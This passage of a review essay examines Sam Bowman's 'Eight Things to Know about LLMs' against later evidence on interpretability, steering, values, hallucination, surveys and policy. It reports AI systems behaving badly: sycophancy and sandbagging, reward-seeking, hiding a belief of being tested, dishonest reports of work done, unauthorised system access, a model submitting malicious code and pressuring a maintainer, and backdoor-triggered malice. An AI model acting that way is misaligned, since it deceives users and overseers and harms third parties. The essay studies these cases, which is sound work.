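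Labelling a model's parts also isn't enough to explain its behavior. Bowman complained that no technique could lay out the "knowledge, reasoning, or goals" behind an output. A "John" neuron helps explain how a model recalled a name, but it is much harder to tell from neurons whether a model agreed with a user because the user was right or because the user wanted agreement.

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer mainly aim to explain models fully. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar change. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less.

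Anthropic's newer tools reflect these priorities. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so.

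### Easier to teach, harder to check

That finding is directly relevant to Bowman's fourth claim, that no technique reliably steers LLMs. He writes that as models get better at human language and concepts, they more easily learn the general rule a developer intends, and many control methods work better on larger models, at least for simple tasks. But he adds that more capable models can also better recognise the circumstances of their training, which makes them more likely to learn to behave well in those circumstances and to competently do something else in others.

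Bowman's main example is sycophancy, in which a model gives answers that fit the user's stated beliefs. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short self-description by an imaginary user, then a question on which people disagree. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models' answers matched the user's apparent view more than 90% of the time. Bowman also describes what he calls sandbagging, in which models tend to endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated. He thought such problems probably contributed to the manipulative behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which the company had tested extensively.

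Sycophancy proved hard to get rid of. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update had done well on its standard tests.

A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves like one that tries to please its users, because the grader's scores are meant to reflect what users want. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), they report that later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This suggests that reinforcement learning, the source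 of much recent progress, can by itself push models towards the conduct Bowman worried about. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 would behave.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for such reasons. The model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest with users about what it had and had not done, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe, the report said. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

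One of the clearest cases for Bowman's claim is that OpenAI, a leading developer, trained its best model and got more deception than before. To OpenAI's credit, its tests caught the problem. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, however, so one that behaves well may only have recognised the test. That makes a good result less informative than a bad one, which does show that the model can deceive.

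Anthropic made a similar admission in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that year. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and in three of the incidents a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic blames its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

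Better interpretability has not yet solved the problem of steering models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models by adjusting chosen neurons and did about as well as existing trained methods, which is useful but not an improvement in performance. They also examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

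### Who chooses the values?

Bowman's seventh claim is that developers can change the values an LLM expresses. A freshly pretrained model reflects its training text, including the prejudices in that text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the new values come only from many small judgements by the people who rate the model's answers, and nobody writes those values down.

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's alternative, uses a short list of written principles to train a model. The model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices replace human ratings in reinforcement learning. Bowman writes that a developer can train a model to follow values "simply by writing those values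 down". This is too strong, because the model still has to interpret the principles in situations that their writers never considered.

He also reports a surprising result: models apparently get better at avoiding offensive text when they are trained on labelled examples of it. Korbak and colleagues (2023) left offensive text in the training data and labelled it, so that the model learned to write differently after a "good" label than after a "bad" one. When they then asked for text with the "good" label, the model produced far less offensive material than an ordinary model did.

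Bowman imagined standards bodies that collect views on acceptable behaviour and turn them into constitutions which developers "are encouraged or required to adopt". Anthropic tried part of this the same year. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on it did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less bias on a standard test. But Anthropic's staff had to merge and reword the public's proposals, so the company kept a good deal of influence over the text. It later added a single principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution. OpenAI consulted the public on its own rules for model behaviour in 2025 and adopted some of the suggestions.

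Neither exercise gave outsiders the final say. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) announced a move to help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", but as an employee of the company. Governments have come closer to the "required" part of Bowman's idea. China's 2023 rules for generative AI demand respect for "core socialist values", and a US order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. These measures show Bowman was right that outsiders can regulate a model's values, though he had pictured more consultation.

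Training can also change a model's values unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant writes such code, as well as how to write it.

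Training here shaped an LLM's values without reliably steering it. A few thousand examples changed the model's typical behaviour a lot, but the change went far beyond what the examples contained, and most of the model's answers were still harmless. Developers have the same difficulty when they train for good behaviour. If training cut a harmful response to one conversation in a million, any ordinary description of the model's values would be favourable. Yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would still give that response about 100 times a day, and its developers couldn't predict when.

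Rare failures also need not be random. In a variant of the experiment, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. The model gave malicious answers to other questions only when they contained that phrase too, so a tester who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong. Interpretability may help detect such behaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models altered in such ways with the same neuron in the original model, and built auditing methods that detect the trained behaviour from the networks' parameters. An outside auditor would need both models' parameters to do the same, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their leading models.

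## What did the essay tell policymakers to expect, and how was it received?

The eight claims describe LLMs as they were in early 2023. In the more speculative closing discussion, Bowman told policymakers what he expected to happen next. He gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score his forecasts exactly, but most have had time to prove right or wrong.

### Fewer falsehoods, more agents

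Bowman's most hopeful forecast was that hallucination, in which an LLM invents plausible falsehoods, would decline significantly, perhaps soon. Experiments suggested that models already track internally which statements are true, and that larger models do this better, so developers mainly had to find a way to use that information. He also expected openly biased and toxic output to become rarer, because models can often recognise it when asked.

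By late 2026, hallucination rates varied widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often, among the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In tests published in October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

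These figures differ from the share of all answers that were wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest is wrong 6% of the time. There is also no matching figure for 2023. Still, at least one developer can now build a model that rarely bluffs, which is roughly what Bowman predicted.

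*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay by a University of Virginia data scientist in the journal *Critical AI*, gives a reason to expect the problem to last. LLMs learn a word's meaning from the words that appear near it, and nothing in their design connects the word to the thing it refers to. On this view, false statements follow from the design, and even true ones are true by accident, because the model cannot check them. The author concedes that errors were already becoming rarer as people trained models to avoid them.

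This argument is weaker than it seems. Li's Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, yet it formed a usable representation of the board, so training on symbols alone doesn't determine what a network can represent. And if the design determined how often models bluff, we would expect similar rates among models that all learn largely from text, but their rates range from 4% to 59%.

Human workers check only some of a model's factual claims during training. Bowman worried that a model able to predict which ones they will check might learn to be truthful about those and careless about the rest, and so look more trustworthy than it is. A benchmark made up of checkable questions could easily miss this.

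Bowman also expected companies to deploy LLMs as agents, which make plans and carry them out over many steps, in fields such as software engineering. This was a good forecast. Writing machine-checkable proofs of software's security properties used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

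Bowman warned that an agent might remain effective while pursuing the wrong goal. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled, and the institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unrelated to the test, it attacked no less often.

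Bowman thought that developers had little influence over which skills a model acquires. GPT-4, for instance, could at first teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to work hard to remove the skill. The Chinese company Moonshot provided a partial test of Bowman's view in 2026, when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Moonshot's choice reduced the model's hacking ability, but by little compared with the general rise in ability.

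Finally, he expected a rapidly growing range of risks, which would call for stricter standards of safety and oversight. The hacking scores and the attack on the maintainer fit the prediction of growing risks. The call for stricter standards is a judgement about what governments ought to do, and they have moved both toward and away from such standards. An amendment to the EU's AI Act banned apps that make fake nude images from 2 December 2026, but it also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

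### What the surveys found

Bowman cited two surveys to show that researchers broadly shared the worry about catastrophe. He reported both numbers inaccurately, and lay readers were likely to remember them.

The smaller error is in Bowman's account of a survey he had helped to run. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Bowman writes that 36% of 480 researchers agreed. The survey had 480 respondents, but the 36% covers only the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of all researchers who had done so. The figure also excludes anyone who called the question ill-posed or felt too poorly informed to answer. At most 118 people agreed, some of them only weakly.

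Michael and colleagues think the figure understates serious concern, because some respondents said they would have agreed to something milder than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. The sample was also lopsided. 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. The result is not an estimate of risk, because people can find an event plausible and still think it very unlikely.

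The second error is more serious. Bowman writes that most of 738 machine-learning researchers saw a more than 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%. But they asked only a random subset this question, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, count 162 answers to it.

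The median answer was 10%, so at most half of the 162 respondents can have put the chance above 10%. Bowman could correctly have said that at least half put it at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues made the same slip in reporting the 2023 answers to this question. They write in one place that 51% of respondents gave "greater than 10%" and in another that 51% gave "at least 10%". Only the second can be right, because no median on their extinction questions was above 10%.

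Bowman also left out the end of the question when he quoted it. The words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" followed "extinction", so some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Bowman's readers would have seen a median half as high if he had chosen a more broadly worded question. Another random group, of 149 people, estimated the chance that AI would lead to extinction or disempowerment in any way at all, and their median was 5%. The lower figure is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways this could happen. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggests that the difference may arise because different people answered the two questions and the typical answer lies near the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts adds that people sometimes judge a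 specific story to be more likely than a general one.

Critics have questioned who answers these surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored her invitation. She suspects that respondents are more likely to be junior, or keen to have their voices heard. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation didn't mention risk. The median answer among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

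That is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the result, but it doesn't show that anyone's guess was well informed, and Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates. Other groups have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues describe, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

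Bowman's conclusion that such concerns are "fairly broadly shared" still seems fair with the corrected numbers. Some people close to the technology are more worried than the typical respondent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some observers dismissed the statement as fear marketing shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

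### Bloggers and a law professor

The survey figures were reported less accurately as they spread. On 10 April 2023 The Next Platform wrote that the data "suggests there is a greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction through loss of control, which made the opinion of some researchers look like a measured probability. The article recommended the essay to "damned near everyone".

Other early readers liked it too. On 5 April the programmer Simon Willison had linked to Bowman's "unpublished paper" and praised it as succinct and readable. That same month, *Eight Things to Know about LLMS*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it a good overview and drew a lesson that Bowman had not spelled out. The post argued that people have reason to worry even if they don't believe in a superintelligence that destroys the world, because AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's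 understanding of them, and people will use it widely before they understand it. This is a fair conclusion from the claims about scaling and interpretation and doesn't depend on the surveys.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor, reviewed the essay for legal scholars in Jotwell on 20 June 2023. He called it an "ideal field guide" and considered what it meant for intent and causation in law.

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fraud also generally requires a guilty state of mind, called scienter. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses someone of arson. Grimmelmann writes that the law will have to decide when to treat the chatbot as a text-generating algorithm, like someone throwing darts at a dictionary,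 and when to treat it as something that can act with malice. Bowman's third claim makes it harder to take the first view for granted, because a model that represents facts internally may have represented the truth while producing the falsehood.

Courts also need to know what caused an output. In a copyright case, for example, they may have to decide whether the defendant subconsciously copied the plaintiff's work. Because experts can't yet determine an LLM's reasons from its inner workings, Grimmelmann concludes that AI research gives courts "very little purchase" on such questions. Interpretability has improved since then, but a court would need a reliable explanation of one disputed sentence, which is much harder to provide than a description of what a neuron usually does. A court could instead ask whether the company took reasonable care, but the claims about unpredictable skills and unreliable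 steering would make it hard to say what the company should have foreseen or prevented.

Grimmelmann sometimes went further than Bowman. He inferred from the essay that progress has no necessary limit, whereas Bowman claimed only that human performance is not the limit. He also called LLMs "syntactic engines (or stochastic parrots)", although Bowman presented the evidence of internal representations as a challenge to that view. But he added a good example to Bowman's warning that brief interactions with LLMs are often misleading: GPT-4 could solve programming-contest problems posted online before its training cutoff, but not ones posted even a week later.

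### In government papers

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, closely resembles the essay in places. It explains that LLMs get predictably better at guessing the next word as developers add computation and data, then says that nobody can reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model will gain. These are Bowman's first two claims, in the same order. The paper also warns that models may be more capable than tests indicate, and gives the example of asking a model to think step by step.

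The discussion paper and Bowman's essay share several sources. The officials use a graph from Hoffmann and colleagues to illustrate scaling and one from Wei and colleagues to illustrate emergence, and they cite Perez and colleagues on sycophancy. Bowman cites all three papers, but his name does not appear in the discussion paper's first 277 notes.

The discussion paper and Bowman's essay share sources, but these are among the best known in the field, so the overlap is weak evidence that the essay influenced the paper. The essay was also not the first to pair predictable progress with unpredictable skills. For both points, Bowman cites a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, whose title begins *Predictability and Surprise*. Officials could have found the argument there or heard it from their expert reviewers, who included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The discussion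 paper doesn't establish that officials used Bowman's essay.

A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), like Bowman's essay, discusses scaling and then emergence. The officials who wrote it drew on more than 50 experts but were more cautious than Bowman about what experts say. They note that surveys about future AI can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. They also warn that AI companies' need to attract investors and users is "highly likely" to influence what industry figures say in public and in private.

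### Objections to the essay as a whole

That warning applies directly to an essay about what researchers in private laboratories believe, but none of the four reviewers raised it. The essay seems to have attracted no critique of its own, so the objections that follow are ones its readers could reasonably make, not ones taken from a named critic.

Opinion could differ considerably between the laboratories and the wider field. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Only 17% of all respondents thought that scaled-up versions of existing methods would solve practically any important problem in language technology, though on average they guessed that 47% would agree. Bowman's claims do not depend on so strong a view. But policymakers could easily mistake a consensus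 among LLM developers for one among researchers in general.

Bowman says whose views he is reporting. He also cites a contrary result from the same survey, in which 51% of respondents thought that some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts. That would limit what LLMs can do. And in early 2023 the developers knew things that outsiders didn't. The UK government paper also notes that people inside the companies may have a clearer idea of what their next models will do. Bowman's employment at Anthropic raises a similar objection, which he addresses only by listing his affiliation on the title page and advising readers to cite the original sources.

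Bowman almost entirely concedes the objection about unreviewed research. He writes that surprising claims about LLMs often come from "messy, fallible science", though he adds that conventional wisdom about them often rests on shaky foundations too. He therefore advises people to make important decisions in ways that would still work if some of their assumptions were wrong. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't excuse the mistake in the survey figures, since AI Impacts had published the median and the full question. Anyone who checked his sources, as he advised, could have found it.

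Bowman says little about present harms. He lists environmental damage, privacy, the concentration of power and a few other issues in one sentence, with references, and warns in a footnote that openly racist output is only part of how LLMs interact with racism. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), which the UK discussion paper cites, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna complained that the wider debate also paid too little attention to present harms.

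Bowman says in his defence that he wanted to cover points newcomers tend to miss, and that the technical literature can't settle whether rapid progress is good. This is convincing for the eight claims but less convincing for the surveys, because he chose to tell readers how many researchers feared extinction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern various problems deserved over the next thirty years. They found that 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes, and 71% did for worsening economic inequality. Bowman couldn't have known these results, but a policymaker who relied on his essay would have read much more about extinction than about either problem.
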